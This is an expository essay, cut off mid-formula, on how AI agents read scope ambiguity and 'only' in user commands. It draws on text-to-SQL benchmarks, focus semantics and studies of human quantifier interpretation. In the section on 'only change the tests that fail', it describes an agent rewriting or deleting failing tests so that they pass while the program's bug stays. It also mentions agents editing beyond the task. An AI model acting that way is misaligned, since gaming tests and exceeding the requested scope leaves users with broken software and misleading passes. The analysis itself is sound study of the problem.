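This produced 501 questions with scope ambiguity. One of them is "What activities does each gym offer?" Suppose that North offers yoga and boxing, South offers yoga and spinning, and West offers yoga and Pilates. Applied to these gyms and slightly simplified, the benchmark's template gives two queries. The first is for what Saparina and Lapata call the collective reading:

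```sql
SELECT c.name
FROM Gyms_Classes gc
JOIN Classes c ON gc.class_id = c.id
GROUP BY c.id
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT gc.gym_id) = (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Gyms);
```

The table Gyms_Classes has six rows, one for each class at each gym. JOIN looks up the name of each class, and GROUP BY puts the rows for the same class together. HAVING then keeps a class only if the number of different gyms that offer it equals the total number of gyms, three. The result is a single row, yoga.

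The second query is for the distributive reading:

```sql
SELECT g.name, c.name
FROM Gyms_Classes gc
JOIN Classes c ON gc.class_id = c.id
JOIN Gyms g ON gc.gym_id = g.id;
```

This one also looks up the gym's name and prints every pair, so the answer has six rows, from "North, yoga" to "West, Pilates".

"Collective" is a slightly misleading name here, because the gyms don't offer yoga as a group. The two readings differ in scope. On the collective reading, "what" takes scope over "each gym", so the answer should list the activities that every gym offers. On the distributive reading, "each gym" takes wider scope even though it comes later, which makes this the inverse reading.

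For a question, the longer answer is fairly safe, since a user who wanted only the classes common to every gym can find yoga in the list of six. With a command, the wrong reading could do more harm. "Cancel the activities that each gym offers" would remove the three yoga rows on the first reading and the entire timetable on the second.

### What the models did in 2024

Saparina and Lapata tested six models, including GPT-4o. In one set-up, they told the model that a question might be ambiguous and asked it to write a query for each reading. In the other, they gave the model ordinary instructions and took its five most probable outputs. They mainly measured recall, the share of the correct queries that the model found.

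The best model, Llama 3 70B, recovered 31% of the readings of ambiguous questions, against 66% for clear ones. These two figures come from different set-ups, but the gap hardly changes if we stick to the first, where they are 30.7% and 64.5%. The results for that set-up by type were:

| Type of ambiguity | Recall, ambiguous | Recall, clear | All readings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 41.5% | 90.4% | 2.9% |
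| Attachment | 12.7% | 24.0% | 0.3% |
| Vagueness | 35.6% | 69.4% | 4.6% |

In attachment ambiguity, it is unclear which words a phrase belongs to. In "show screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire", the contract may apply to both jobs or only to the editors. The model did badly on these questions even when they were clear, so its low score is weak evidence about how it handles ambiguity. In the vague questions, a word fits several parts of the database. For example, "where" could mean a city or a neighbourhood.

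Every scope question has two correct SQL queries, one for each reading, so a model that always gives exactly one of them has a recall of 50%. Llama's 41.5% therefore doesn't mean that it failed to understand most of the questions. The table implies that it found exactly one reading for about 77% of them, both for 2.9%, and neither for the remaining 20%.

When the model found at least one scope reading, 83.5% of its correct predictions were distributive. This preference may be sensible, since most people who ask what each gym offers probably want the list for each gym. AMBROSIA doesn't measure how often people choose each reading, so it can't show that the preference is wrong. But when explicitly asked for all the readings, the model rarely gave the second one.

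The model's second query was often only a variation on the first. For "What kind of crop does each farm offer?", it wrote two distributive queries that differed in the word DISTINCT, which removes duplicate rows, so both returned the same information. Asking the model directly whether a question was ambiguous didn't help much either, because it answered yes for 81% of the ambiguous questions but also for 74% of the clear ones.

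### Later work on the same benchmark

Those scores are now out of date, but the later papers mostly report results for all three types together, so it is hard to tell how much the handling of scope has improved.

*Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) separates finding the readings from writing the SQL. One model lists the readings in plain English, a second is trained to add any that are missing, and a third translates each reading into SQL. This method found all the readings of 18.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 0.9% when a small model wrote the queries directly. Part of the gain came from using a larger model for the SQL, but the figure was still 10.9% with a small one. Even when the third model received readings written by people, it produced a complete set of correct queries only 49.0% of the time, so many of the remaining errors were in the SQL.

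Training made a larger difference. For *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), Saparina and Lapata trained a model with only 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. On ambiguous questions, the reward was the share of correct readings that the model found. On clear questions, it was the share of the model's answers that were correct, so inventing extra readings lowered it. The method is called IntentRL, and these are its results on 131 ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA:

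| Model | Recall | All readings found |
|---|---|---|
| Same small model before training | 22.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 50.3% | 16.0% |
| IntentRL | 82.4% | 74.1% |

More thinking time raised GPT-5.4's share of complete answers only a little, from 8.4% at low effort to 16.0% at high effort. The mix of training questions mattered much more. Clear questions outnumbered ambiguous ones in the original data, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without this step, training usually rewarded giving a single answer, and the share of complete answers fell from 74.1% to 9.2%.

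IntentRL was trained on other AMBROSIA questions, which gave it an advantage over the general models. It also did well on a second benchmark, AmbiQT, without further training. But AmbiQT's ambiguities concern names and table layout, so that result is no evidence that IntentRL's skill with "each" carries over to new kinds of sentence.

Saparina and Lapata also tried sampling ten answers to each question from the untrained model, without mentioning ambiguity. For each of the 131 questions, the ten answers missed at least one reading. So, at least with a model this small, getting the same interpretation ten times is no evidence that the command has only one.

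*Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires no training. One agent proposes the most likely reading, and a second agent has to find a different reading that the wording supports. The system runs a query for each and drops any reading whose result duplicates another's. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, it produced all the correct results and no extra ones for 49.1% of 440 questions, against 20.2% for IntentRL. Only 131 of these questions were ambiguous, so a system that adds needless readings does badly on this measure. IntentRL was better at finding every correct result, at 82.3% against 75.8%, but it gave extra results for 76% of the questions.

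Comparing results works well for queries that only read data. When a command would delete files, an agent can instead list the files each reading would delete, since it can't carry out both deletions to see which one the user prefers. If the lists are identical, the ambiguity makes no difference in that case.

*PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) lets the user narrow down the readings by answering questions. GPT-4o writes up to 50 candidate queries, and the program groups those with similar results and asks the user about the difference expected to remove the most uncertainty. In tests with simulated choices, three to five answers often sufficed, both for scope and for the other types of ambiguity. That is more than a question with two readings should need, probably because the candidates also differed in details such as which columns to show.

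The benchmark is simpler than real work. *ARCS* (2026) criticises its tiny artificial databases, its reliance on a few templates and its limit of one ambiguity per question. A real command such as "send the managers a report on every project" can easily contain two ambiguities.

Models also have to notice an ambiguity without a hint. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave models AMBROSIA questions without saying that they were ambiguous. A simulated user had one reading in mind and corrected wrong guesses. The models mostly answered immediately. Only 37.6% of conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and 36.0% of those with GPT-5.4 had no wrong assumptions or needless questions. After any corrections, Claude's final accuracy was 53.5% and GPT-5.4's was 66.2%.

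The researchers turned 1,141 questions into 2,689 conversations, one for each reading of each question. A model that always guesses a valid reading without asking would be right on its first attempt in about 42% of the conversations, because only one user per question means the reading it guessed. Both models came close to that limit, which suggests that their main problem was answering without asking, rather than choosing implausible readings.

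## What does "only change the tests that fail" rule out?

The readings of the commands about logs and backups differed in which of two operators took the wider scope. A command with "only" can have several readings even without a second operator, because the words leave open what "only" excludes. Suppose a small project has six files: a source file, which contains the program, and five test files with one test each. Tests 1 and 2 fail, and the other three pass. The agent can edit each file or leave it alone, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible edit sets, meaning sets of files that it edits. "Only change the tests that fail" has two main readings:

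- Project-wide reading: edit nothing except failing tests. The agent may edit test 1, test 2, both or neither, which makes 4 edit sets.
- Test-suite reading: of the tests, edit only the failing ones. This protects tests 3, 4 and 5 but puts no limit on the source file, which makes 8.

The project-wide reading is stricter, since the 4 edit sets it allows are all among the 8 allowed by the test-suite reading. The difference matters most when the fault is in the program. Suppose the program should add 20% tax to a price of 100, but a misplaced decimal point makes it return 102 instead of 120. Tests 1 and 2 expect 120, so they fail, and the user wants all five tests to pass. On the test-suite reading, the agent can correct the decimal point. On the project-wide reading, it can only make the tests pass by changing tests 1 and 2 to expect 102, which leaves the bug in the program.

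The project-wide reading allows 4 edit sets, and only the one that contains both failing tests can end with every test passing. The test-suite reading allows 8, and 5 of them can end that way: the same set and the four that include the source file.

The project-wide reading makes sense when the program is right and the tests are out of date. If the tax rate had fallen to 2%, the correct result would be 102, and a user giving the same command would want the edit that was harmful before.

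The test-suite reading does not forbid editing the source file, but permission to edit it still has to come from somewhere else, such as an earlier request to fix the tax calculation. Agents that edit more than the user asked for can go beyond the task on any reading of "only".

### Must the agent change the failing tests?

"Only" has a positive and a negative part. In an example from Coppock and Beaver, "this is only for fun", the positive part is what remains without "only", "this is for fun". The negative part is that it has no other purpose. In the tests command, the positive part is "change the tests that fail", and it is unclear whether the user is ordering the agent to do this or merely allowing it. The counts above assumed that the user allows it. If the user orders it, both failing tests must be in the edit set:

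| Reading | Failing tests may change | Failing tests must change |
|---|---|---|
| Project-wide | 4 | 1 |
| Test-suite | 8 | 2 |

The right response to the misplaced decimal point is to repair the source file and nothing else, but that complies with just one of these four versions. Editing both failing tests and nothing else complies with all four, so an agent that looked for an outcome to fit every version would write the bug into the tests.

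Haida and Repp (2012), in *'Only' in Imperatives*, show that a command with "only" can either permit or require the action it names. In their first conversation, someone announces a plan to paint the tables and is told, "only paint the ROUND table!" This forbids painting the others and merely allows painting the round one. In the second conversation, the speaker has already asked for all the tables to be painted, and the other person complains of being tired. The speaker replies, "OK, only paint the ROUND table!", which requires painting the round one but no longer requires painting the others.

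Haida and Repp support the first judgement by noting that the person who wanted to paint can reply "OK, if I do some painting". This reply would make no sense if the command ordered the person to paint the round table. The same reply sounds odd after "don't paint the SQUARE table!" They conclude that the command with "only" applies just to situations in which the person paints at all.

The second conversation can also happen with an agent. Suppose the user has told it to convert all five tests to a new format, the agent reports that this will take all day, and the user answers "OK, only change the tests that fail". The agent must then change tests 1 and 2, which fail, and may change the other three, so 8 combinations are allowed. If the same sentence prohibited changing the other three, it would allow 4. Both readings allow changing tests 1 and 2 and no others, but they share no other combination,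 so neither is stricter.

The second conversation is also a problem for the linguist Paul Portner's well-known theory of commands. In this theory, a command adds an item to the listener's to-do list, and an order followed by a conflicting permission leaves the listener free to choose between them. With three tables, the list would contain "paint all the tables" and "paint no table but the round one". The listener could then paint all three or just the round one, but surely painting two would be fine as well. Haida and Repp avoid this by giving each table its own entry. An agent that stored "convert all five tests" as a single task could similarly treat converting two or all five as its only options, when three or four would also do.

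### How focus supplies the alternatives

The negative part of "only" excludes a set of alternatives, which stress helps to determine in speech. Pasternak (2026) illustrates this with a standard pair of examples in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*. Suppose Mary gave her teacher and her friend one book each, and gave nothing else to anyone. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is then true, because her teacher got nothing besides the book. "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false, because her friend got a book too.

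The usual explanation comes from the linguist Mats Rooth. Erlewine and Kotek (2014), in *Unifying focus (Rooth, 1992)*, set out the steps, which for Mary's gift are:

1. Find the focus, the part of the sentence that the speaker stresses or contrasts. In the true sentence it is "a book".
2. Replace the focus with other things of the same kind. This gives alternatives such as "gave her teacher a pen" and "gave her teacher a cake".
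3. Let the context cut the list down to the alternatives that matter. Call the result C.
4. Exclude everything in C except what the sentence describes.

In symbols, the last step is:

∀P [(P ∈ C ∧ P(m)) → P = Q]

Here m is Mary, P stands for any property, Q is the property of having given her teacher a book, and ∈ means "is in". If Mary has a property in C, it is Q.

The third step is necessary because the full list usually includes absurd alternatives. In "Mary only READ *The Recognitions*", the focus is "read", so the alternatives are all the relations a person can have to a novel, including having been born in the same millennium as its author. If C included that one, Mary's date of birth could make the sentence false. Similarly, running the tests may write a log file, and nobody would take "only change the tests that fail" to forbid that, so even the project-wide reading needs a limited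 C.

The two main readings of the tests command are the same formula with a different C:

∀x [(x ∈ C ∧ edit(x)) → failing-test(x)]

C contains all six files on the project-wide reading and the five tests on the test-suite reading, so choosing between the readings is more like deciding which logs "all the logs" covers than deciding the order of "not" and "all".

Earlier sentences can settle C. *Squiggly issues*, by Riester and Kamp, gives the example of a couple who have invited all of the mother's siblings but neglected the father's relatives. When one of them then says "we have only invited uncle THEodore", this excludes the father's other relatives but not the mother's siblings. "Some of these tests are out of date, so only change the tests that fail" favours the test-suite reading in the same way, because the conversation is about tests.

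The agent's plan before the command is another clue. In *only*, Roberts (2011) mentions a possible third part of the meaning of "only", that the speaker is describing less than one might have expected. If the agent has just proposed rewriting the whole program, a user who says "only" probably wants to protect the program. If it has proposed rewriting all five tests, the user probably wants to protect the three that pass.

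Moving the stress in the tests command gives more readings than the main two:

| Stress and focus | Alternatives | What the command excludes |
|---|---|---|
| only CHANGE the tests that fail | deleting them, skipping them | doing anything else to the failing tests |
| only change the TESTS that fail | other things that fail, such as scripts | editing failing things that aren't tests |
| only change the tests that FAIL, focus on "fail" | tests that pass | editing passing tests |
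| only change the tests that FAIL, focus on the whole phrase | all the other files | editing anything but failing tests |

The stress is on the same word in the last two rows, the test-suite and project-wide readings. This can happen because the focus can be larger than the part the speaker stresses. In "uncle Theodore", the speaker stresses one syllable of the name, but the focus is the whole phrase. Hearing the user say the command aloud would therefore not necessarily tell the agent whether it may edit the source file.

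### Deleting tests, and tests that start to fail later

The first row of the table is easy to overlook. Ramsay, in *Focus on "Only" and "Not"*, gives three versions of "I only borrowed your car". Stress on "car" means the speaker took none of your other possessions, stress on "your" means they took nobody else's car, and stress on "borrowed" means they did nothing else to the car, such as stealing it. Like the third version, "only CHANGE the tests that fail" rules out doing anything else to those tests, such as deleting or skipping them.

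We have to count deletion separately from editing, so the agent can leave, edit or delete each of the six files, which gives 3⁶ = 729 end states. The "change, don't delete" reading rules out only those in which a failing test has been deleted, which leaves 2² × 3⁴ = 324. It still allows the agent to edit or delete the source file and the passing tests.

The project-wide reading has the opposite weakness. If deleting a file counts as changing it, the agent may delete tests 1 and 2, and all the remaining tests will then pass. A user who wants to prevent this should forbid deletion separately, because stressing a different word in the command can't impose both limits.

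"Fail" is also ambiguous about time. The user may mean the tests that fail when the agent receives the command, which are tests 1 and 2. Or the user may mean whichever tests are failing at each point as the agent works. On the project-wide reading, both interpretations give the same number of edit sets, because the source file stays the same and so the passing tests presumably keep passing.

On the test-suite reading it makes a large difference. The agent could edit the program in a way that breaks test 3, and it would then be allowed to edit test 3. If it can break any test this way, it can edit any of the 32 combinations of tests once it has edited the source file. Adding the 4 edit sets that leave the source file alone gives 36 permitted edit sets instead of 8, so the command hardly protects the passing tests.

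A fixed list can be too strict, though. If the agent gives a function a clearer name, test 3 may fail just because it still uses the old one. The sensible fix is to update the name in test 3, but a fixed list forbids that.

### "Not only" and "only if"

Negating "only" reverses its negative part and keeps the positive one. In *Just exhaustification*, Panizza and Chierchia use the example "Mary did not only talk to John", which means she talked to John and at least one other person. "Don't only change the tests that fail" should likewise mean "change the failing tests and something else".

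On the project-wide reading, "something else" can be any of the other four files, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible edit sets. On the test-suite reading, at least one of the three passing tests must change and the source file is optional, so there are 7 × 2 = 14. The project-wide reading is therefore looser here, although it was stricter in the original command. The extra edit set is the source file and the two failing tests, which may well be what the user is asking for.

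Linguists disagree about why the positive part survives negation. Laurence Horn proposed in 1969 that it is a presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted. Some think the sentence literally states it. Others think listeners infer it, because someone who believed that John didn't swim would say "nobody swims" instead of "only John swims". Roberts argues that the sentence does state that John swims, but as background, and that "not" usually applies to the main point. Jayez and van Tiel report experiments suggesting that dropping Horn's theory altogether would be too radical. The choice of theory makes little difference for a plain command, because none of them determines whether the positive part is an order or a permission.

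That question returns with "only if", which people often confuse with "if". Compare "deploy if the tests pass" with "deploy only if the tests pass":

| What happens | "Deploy if …" | "Deploy only if …" |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, agent deploys | allowed | allowed |
| Tests pass, agent doesn't deploy | ruled out | allowed |
| Tests fail, agent deploys | allowed | ruled out |
| Tests fail, agent doesn't deploy | allowed | allowed |

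In logical notation, the first command is pass → deploy and the second is deploy → pass. Each rules out a different one of the four outcomes.

The table covers only the negative part of "only if". The positive part is the first command, which is what remains when "only" is removed from the second. If the positive part is also an order, the second command rules out both outcomes and means "if and only if". A user who types "deploy only if the tests pass" before going to bed will be annoyed if the tests pass overnight and the agent doesn't deploy. But "skip the safety check only if a supervisor agrees" does not order the agent to skip the check whenever a supervisor agrees.

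Many people would also take "deploy if the tests pass" to forbid deployment when the tests fail, although it doesn't literally say that. "If the tests pass, deploy; otherwise, don't" states both the order and the prohibition, so neither has to be inferred. If the user only wants to restrict deployment, "don't deploy unless the tests pass" sounds less like an order to deploy than "deploy only if the tests pass" does.

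### Where to put "only"

Style guides have long prescribed a position for "only" to make its meaning clear. According to the handbook by Berry and colleagues, it should come immediately before the word or phrase it limits. By this rule, "I only smoke Winstons", an old advertising jingle, means that the singer does nothing with Winstons but smoke them. Someone who smokes no other brand would say "I smoke only Winstons". "Only change the tests that fail" would then mean that the agent may change the failing tests but not delete them, and a user who wants to protect other files would write "change only the tests that fail".

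Most native speakers put "only" before the verb whatever it limits, as Berry and colleagues admit. They observe that two people understand each other if both know the rule or neither does, but may not if just one does. An agent has users of both kinds and usually can't tell which kind it is dealing with. Sometimes both meanings are reasonable, as in Berry and colleagues' example "I only nap after lunch", which can mean that the speaker naps at no other time or does nothing else after lunch.

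Position can matter a great deal in rules about access. The handbook cites an essay by Peter Neumann that moves "only" through the sentence "I said he thought secret users may write secret data" and finds 15 versions. Three of them end in the following ways:

- "only secret users may write secret data", so nobody else may write it
- "secret users may only write secret data", so perhaps they may not read it
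- "secret users may write only secret data", so they may not write anything else.

Neumann lists six more versions that differ only in spoken emphasis.

Moving "only" helps less with the tests command. "Change only the tests that fail" makes the "don't delete" reading unlikely, but C can still contain all six files or just the five tests. "Change a test only if it fails" works better. It gives the test-suite reading because it sets a condition on each test and puts no limit on the source file.

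Word order may also affect the positive part. Some British English speakers told Haida and Repp that "paint only the round table" can forbid painting the other tables but can't excuse a tired person from painting them. "Only paint the round table" can do both. Haida and Repp say this needs more data.

Typing removes the other clue, since a typed sentence has no stress unless the writer adds capitals, bold or italics. Software that turns speech into plain text removes it too. A user can dictate "only CHANGE the tests that fail" with perfectly clear emphasis, and the agent will receive the same words as from a user who stressed "fail". Longer wordings are more reliable:

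| What the user wants | Wording | Edit sets |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tests may change, nothing else | You may edit the tests that fail now. Don't edit any other file. | 4 |
| Failing tests must change, nothing else | Edit both tests that fail now, and no other file. | 1 |
| Passing tests must stay as they are | You may edit the source file and the tests that fail now, but no other tests. | 8 |
| The program needs repair | Fix the source file. Don't edit any tests. | 1 |

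"Don't delete or skip any tests" can be added to any of them. The last wording doesn't contain "only" or mention failing tests, but it is probably what many people with a buggy program mean.

### Can language models use focus?

Pasternak tested whether language models connect stress with the right alternatives. The 282 test items each have a short context and two sentences that differ only in what is stressed, and 52 of them contain "only". In one of those 52, Larry's Pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else. "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" follows from this, but "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar" doesn't, since the pub might serve food there too. Stress was marked in one of eight common forms, using capitals, underlining or several kinds of markup for bold, italics and emphasis.

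The test covered seventeen open models, with 600 million to 35 billion parameters, and used three methods. The first compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences after the context. The second, forced choice, had the model pick the better sentence from the pair. The third had it judge whether each sentence was acceptable, one at a time. Guessing would score 50% on each method.

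On the first method, all seventeen models did better than chance. Small models did badly when they had to answer a question about the sentences, but the best large ones did very well at forced choice. Across all six kinds of item, Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% with one prompt and 91.7% with another, and Qwen3.5 27B reached 91.3%. Pasternak gives no exact percentage for "only", but the best model in each family mostly had high accuracy on it, and lower accuracy on "too".

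Some words attract stress in any context, so a model might do well without using the context. Pasternak ran the items again with the contexts removed, and the larger models scored only slightly above chance. In a second experiment, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold with random strings of symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Scores fell, but every model still scored above chance on the first method, so the models have apparently learned something more general than what capitals mean.

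An agent's task is harder than this, because Pasternak's models were given the facts and had to choose the sentence that fitted them, while an agent is given the sentence and must work out what the user wants. The items were also statements rather than commands, and one word or phrase was always marked. A user who types "only change the tests that fail" usually marks nothing, so even a perfect score on these items would not show which files a model would edit.

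*Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (Mikami and Yanaka, 2026) also bears on the positive part of "only". It had seven models judge whether one sentence follows from another in 5,737 problems. Japanese has two common words for "only", "dake" and "shika", and "shika" requires a negative verb. With "shika", "Only Taro came" is "Taro-shika ko-nakatta", which differs by one particle from "Taro-wa ko-nakatta", meaning "Taro did not come".

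GPT-5.2 had the best overall accuracy, 85.1%, but it got only 41.5% on the problems about presuppositions. Most of those concern words for "also" and "even", so that figure says little about "only". The separate results for the two words are:

| Presupposition problems | Number | GPT-5.2 | Range for all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shika" | 83 | 54.2% | 47.0–83.7% |
| "dake" | 47 | 83.0% | 67.0–100% |

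One typical error involved the equivalent of "perhaps only Ichiro came as a customer". Mikami and Yanaka hold that this sentence presupposes that Ichiro came, and that "perhaps" applies just to the claim that no one else did. One model's reasoning treated his visit as merely possible too. However, the two rows aren't a fair comparison of the words, because linguists usually think "dake" alone has no presupposition, and some of the "dake" problems use "dake-wa" instead.

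The study also compared the numerical representations that five of the models form of whole sentences. A "shika" sentence was on average closer to the plain negative, which contradicts it, than to the "dake" sentence with the same meaning. The differences in similarity were small, between 0.003 and 0.028 on a scale where identical sentences score 1. The representations seem to reflect shared words more than meaning, but the larger models still usually answered the questions about "shika" and plain negatives correctly.

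English speakers often type "just" instead of "only", but "just" has more meanings. In *Is It JUST Semantics?*, Sheffield, Misra and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to label the sense of "just" in 90 sentences that a linguist wrote to be clear and 149 from film subtitles. The six options included "only", "recently" and mere emphasis. All but the smallest model did much better than chance on the clear sentences. Accuracy on the subtitles was 24 percentage points lower on average, and adding the two preceding lines of dialogue lowered it by another 5. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, gained 10 points from the dialogue, but its accuracy then merely matched that of always answering "only".

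Sheffield and colleagues' list of senses is a good reason to avoid "just" in a restriction, even though they don't report the "only" sense separately and their models are much weaker than the ones that run agents now. "Just change the tests that fail" can be a limit or an impatient way of saying "change the tests that fail", in which case it doesn't forbid edits to any of the six files.

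## How do people settle on a reading?

People usually settle on one reading without noticing the other, so researchers have to find out indirectly which one they have in mind. Kurtzman and MacDonald (1988), in *Interpretation of Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, showed 24 college students a sentence such as "every kid climbed a tree". Next came either "the trees were full of apples" or "the tree was full of apples", and the students had to decide quickly whether it fitted the first sentence. "The trees" fits the surface reading, on which the kids may have climbed different trees. "The tree" fits the inverse reading, on which they all climbed the same one. After "a kid climbed every tree", the second sentence was about the kid or the kids. The students accepted the second sentence this often:

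| Type of sentence | Second sentence fits surface reading | Second sentence fits inverse reading |
|---|---|---|
| Every kid climbed a tree | 81.3% | 25.0% |
| Every kid saw a tree | 72.9% | 62.5% |
| A kid climbed every tree | 87.5% | 14.5% |
| A kid saw every tree | 85.4% | 14.5% |

The 25.0% is probably too high as a measure of the inverse reading, because the surface reading also allows all the kids to have climbed the same tree. Few students reported noticing any ambiguity, but it slowed them down. They took about 3.8 seconds to accept the second sentence after an ambiguous sentence and about 3.1 seconds after a clear one, such as "every kid climbed a different tree".

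### Word order and grammatical role

In "a kid climbed every tree", "a kid" comes first, is the subject and names whoever does the climbing. Any of these three facts could explain why it takes the wider scope. The passive "every tree was climbed by a kid" helps separate these explanations, because "every tree" now comes first while the kid still does the climbing. *Resolution of Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* (1993) reports no clear preference for either reading of passives. It concludes that several principles interact and that word order has little or no effect of its own.

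*The Pragmatics of Quantifier Scope* (AnderBois, Brasoveanu and Henderson, 2012) examined a wider mixture of sentences and reached a different answer. The sentences came from logic puzzles in the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each puzzle question has one correct answer, so solvers generally have to settle on one reading, and the test's writers try not to make them rely on outside knowledge. Linguistics students labelled which quantifier took wider scope in each sentence, and the researchers corrected their work. The analysis covered 358 quantifiers, all subjects or objects in sentences with exactly two quantifiers.

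Both order and role mattered, and order mattered more. For a typical quantifier, the fitted model implies these chances of taking the wider scope:

| | Comes first | Comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 99% | 17% |
| Object | 89% | 2% |

The percentages are rough, because order and role nearly always go together in English and the estimates have wide margins of error.

Commands rarely have a stated subject, only an understood "you". In "assign a reviewer to every ticket", "a reviewer" is the object and "every ticket" follows a preposition, so neither has the subject's advantage in taking wide scope. A 1975 survey by Georgette Ioup, described by AnderBois and colleagues, suggests that phrases after a preposition tend to take scope over objects. Her informants preferred to give "every" the wider scope in "Joan told a child the story at every intersection", although "a child" comes first.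 By that rule, the command more likely means choosing a reviewer separately for each ticket. The survey is fairly weak evidence because Ioup asked people directly how ambiguous the sentences were, and such judgements reflect both what people understand and how they analyse it.

### "Each", "every" and "all"

Ioup also ranked quantifiers from most to least likely to take the wider scope: "each", "every", "all", "most", "many", "several", "some" and "a few". A 2004 study by Marsden, mainly about people learning Japanese, supports ranking "every" above "all". In it, 24 native English speakers rated how well sentences matched pictures on a scale from 0 to 3. When the picture showed the inverse reading, sentences like "someone stroked every cat" averaged 1.96, and sentences like "someone carried all the suitcases" averaged 0.93. "Assign a reviewer to all the tickets" should therefore suggest a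 single reviewer more strongly than "assign a reviewer to each ticket".

In the law-school puzzles, the choice of words predicted scope better than order and grammatical role did. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, order and role together scored 0.859, while the words alone scored 0.982. The 0.982 is probably too high, because AnderBois and colleagues tested the model on the same 358 cases they had fitted it to. The other quantifier in the sentence was at least as informative as the one whose scope they were predicting. In "exactly one child sits in each chair", for instance, "exactly one child" is the subject and comes first, but "each" takes scope over it.

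### The cost of the inverse reading

In *The Structure and Real-time Comprehension of Quantifier Scope Ambiguity* (2004), Anderson gave 38 people sentences such as "a member of the club tested every recipe" and asked whether one member (the surface reading) or several (the inverse reading) had tested recipes. They chose the inverse reading 19% of the time. Twelve people never chose it, and nobody chose it more than 54% of the time. Such forced choices measure preference, so a person who always picks the surface reading may still find the inverse one acceptable.

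Anderson also found that people read a follow-up sentence more slowly if it required the inverse reading ("the members made valuable corrections") than if it required the surface reading ("the member made valuable corrections"). *Scope Interpretation* (He and Fang, 2025) likewise found that people read more slowly when the inverse reading was required, in both English and Chinese, with the difference appearing late in the sentence.

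One explanation is that the inverse reading needs an extra step of hidden movement, which takes effort. Another is that someone who hears "a member" pictures one person and has to revise the picture when they reach "every recipe". The second explanation better fits the students' answers about kids and trees. They often accepted the inverse reading of "every kid saw a tree", which requires no such revision, but hardly ever accepted the inverse reading of "a kid saw every tree".

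### What the reader already expects

World knowledge can keep people from noticing a reading at all, as it does with the inhabitant of every midwestern city. It also explains why Kurtzman and MacDonald's students treated "climbed" and "saw" differently. Several children can easily see the same tree, but they are a little less likely to all climb it.

A few sentences of context can also change people's choices. Anderson put the recipe sentence into a short story about a club preparing a cookbook. When the club's president had asked for a volunteer to test the recipes, readers chose "several members" 19% of the time, the same as without a story. When everyone who had nominated a recipe was required to test it, they chose "several members" 53% of the time. But in the reading-time experiments, the inverse reading still took longer, even after a story that supported it.

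According to Scontras (2018), in *The pragmatics of truth-value judgments*, adults who hear "every horse didn't jump over the fence" consider both "none jumped" and "not all jumped". Children usually accept only "none jumped". In the standard experiment, which goes back to Musolino (1999), two of three horses jump over the fence, and children aged four to six judge the sentence. They typically accept it less than 10% of the time.

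Young children seem able to reach the "not all" reading. Musolino and Lidz (2006) and Viau and colleagues (2010) raised children's acceptance of it to 50–60% with small changes, such as beginning the sentence with "every horse jumped over the log, but …" or first showing all the horses jumping over a log. Both changes lead the child to expect that horses will succeed, which makes "none jumped" less likely and gives the speaker a reason to mention a failure.

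*Plausibility guides interpretation* (2026) tests the same idea on 390 sentences with "every" before "not", taken from transcripts of American radio and television. In one, a caller complains that "everything has moved to California", and a Disney executive replies, "everything has not moved to California", clearly meaning "not all". The researchers asked people to place each sentence on a scale from "none" to "not all", and analysed the answers of 208 native speakers who passed two checks. Of their ratings, 53% fell in the quarter of the scale nearest "not all" and 29% in the quarter nearest "none".

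In 59 of the 390 cases, someone had just stated the positive version, as the caller did, and people favoured "not all" in 50 of these. In a second test, other participants read only the preceding conversation and estimated how likely the positive version was to be true of a random person or thing. These estimates predicted the readings only weakly. An increase from 50% to 73% moved the predicted rating from 0.64 to 0.65, where 1 means "not all". Expectations seem to matter most when someone has stated them.

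### English and Mandarin speakers

Linguists have traditionally held that the Mandarin counterpart of "a child climbed every tree" has only the surface reading. Scontras and colleagues (2017) had English and Mandarin speakers rate how well sentences described photographs of toy figures. On a scale from 1 to 7, English speakers rated "a shark attacked every pirate" 5.6 for the surface reading and 4.5 for the inverse one. Mandarin speakers accepted the inverse reading less readily.

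Part of the difference may come from the words rather than the grammar. When the researchers replaced "a shark" with "one shark", the English rating for the inverse reading fell to 2.1. The Mandarin sentences in this kind of experiment use "yi", which literally means "one", so the English sentence with "one" may be the fairest comparison.

Fang (2023) had native speakers and learners of English and Chinese rate sentences after short stories. According to *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025), inverse readings were harder than surface readings in English but still more acceptable than in Chinese. Fang, Li and Cong cite both studies as evidence that some Mandarin speakers may have the inverse reading, but He and Fang take its lower accessibility in Chinese as confirmation of the traditional view. A low average rating can't settle the question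 on its own, because most speakers may lack the reading or may have it and dislike it.

A Mandarin speaker who types "assign a reviewer to every ticket" in English might therefore be somewhat more likely to mean a single reviewer. But Fang's learners had generally acquired the readings of their second language, so an agent that guessed from a user's first language would often be wrong. The risk is clearer when an agent translates a Mandarin command into English before acting on it, because the English sentence may have a second reading that the user never intended.

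### The Rational Speech Act model

Scontras and Pearl (2021), in *When pragmatics matters more for truth-value judgments*, combine grammar and expectations in one calculation. They use the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener works out what a speaker means by asking why the speaker chose those words. *Scope Ambiguity RSA Model*, a computer version of their model, gives these formulas, slightly rewritten here:

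Literal listener: L0(w | u, i) ∝ 1 if u is true of w on reading i, otherwise 0

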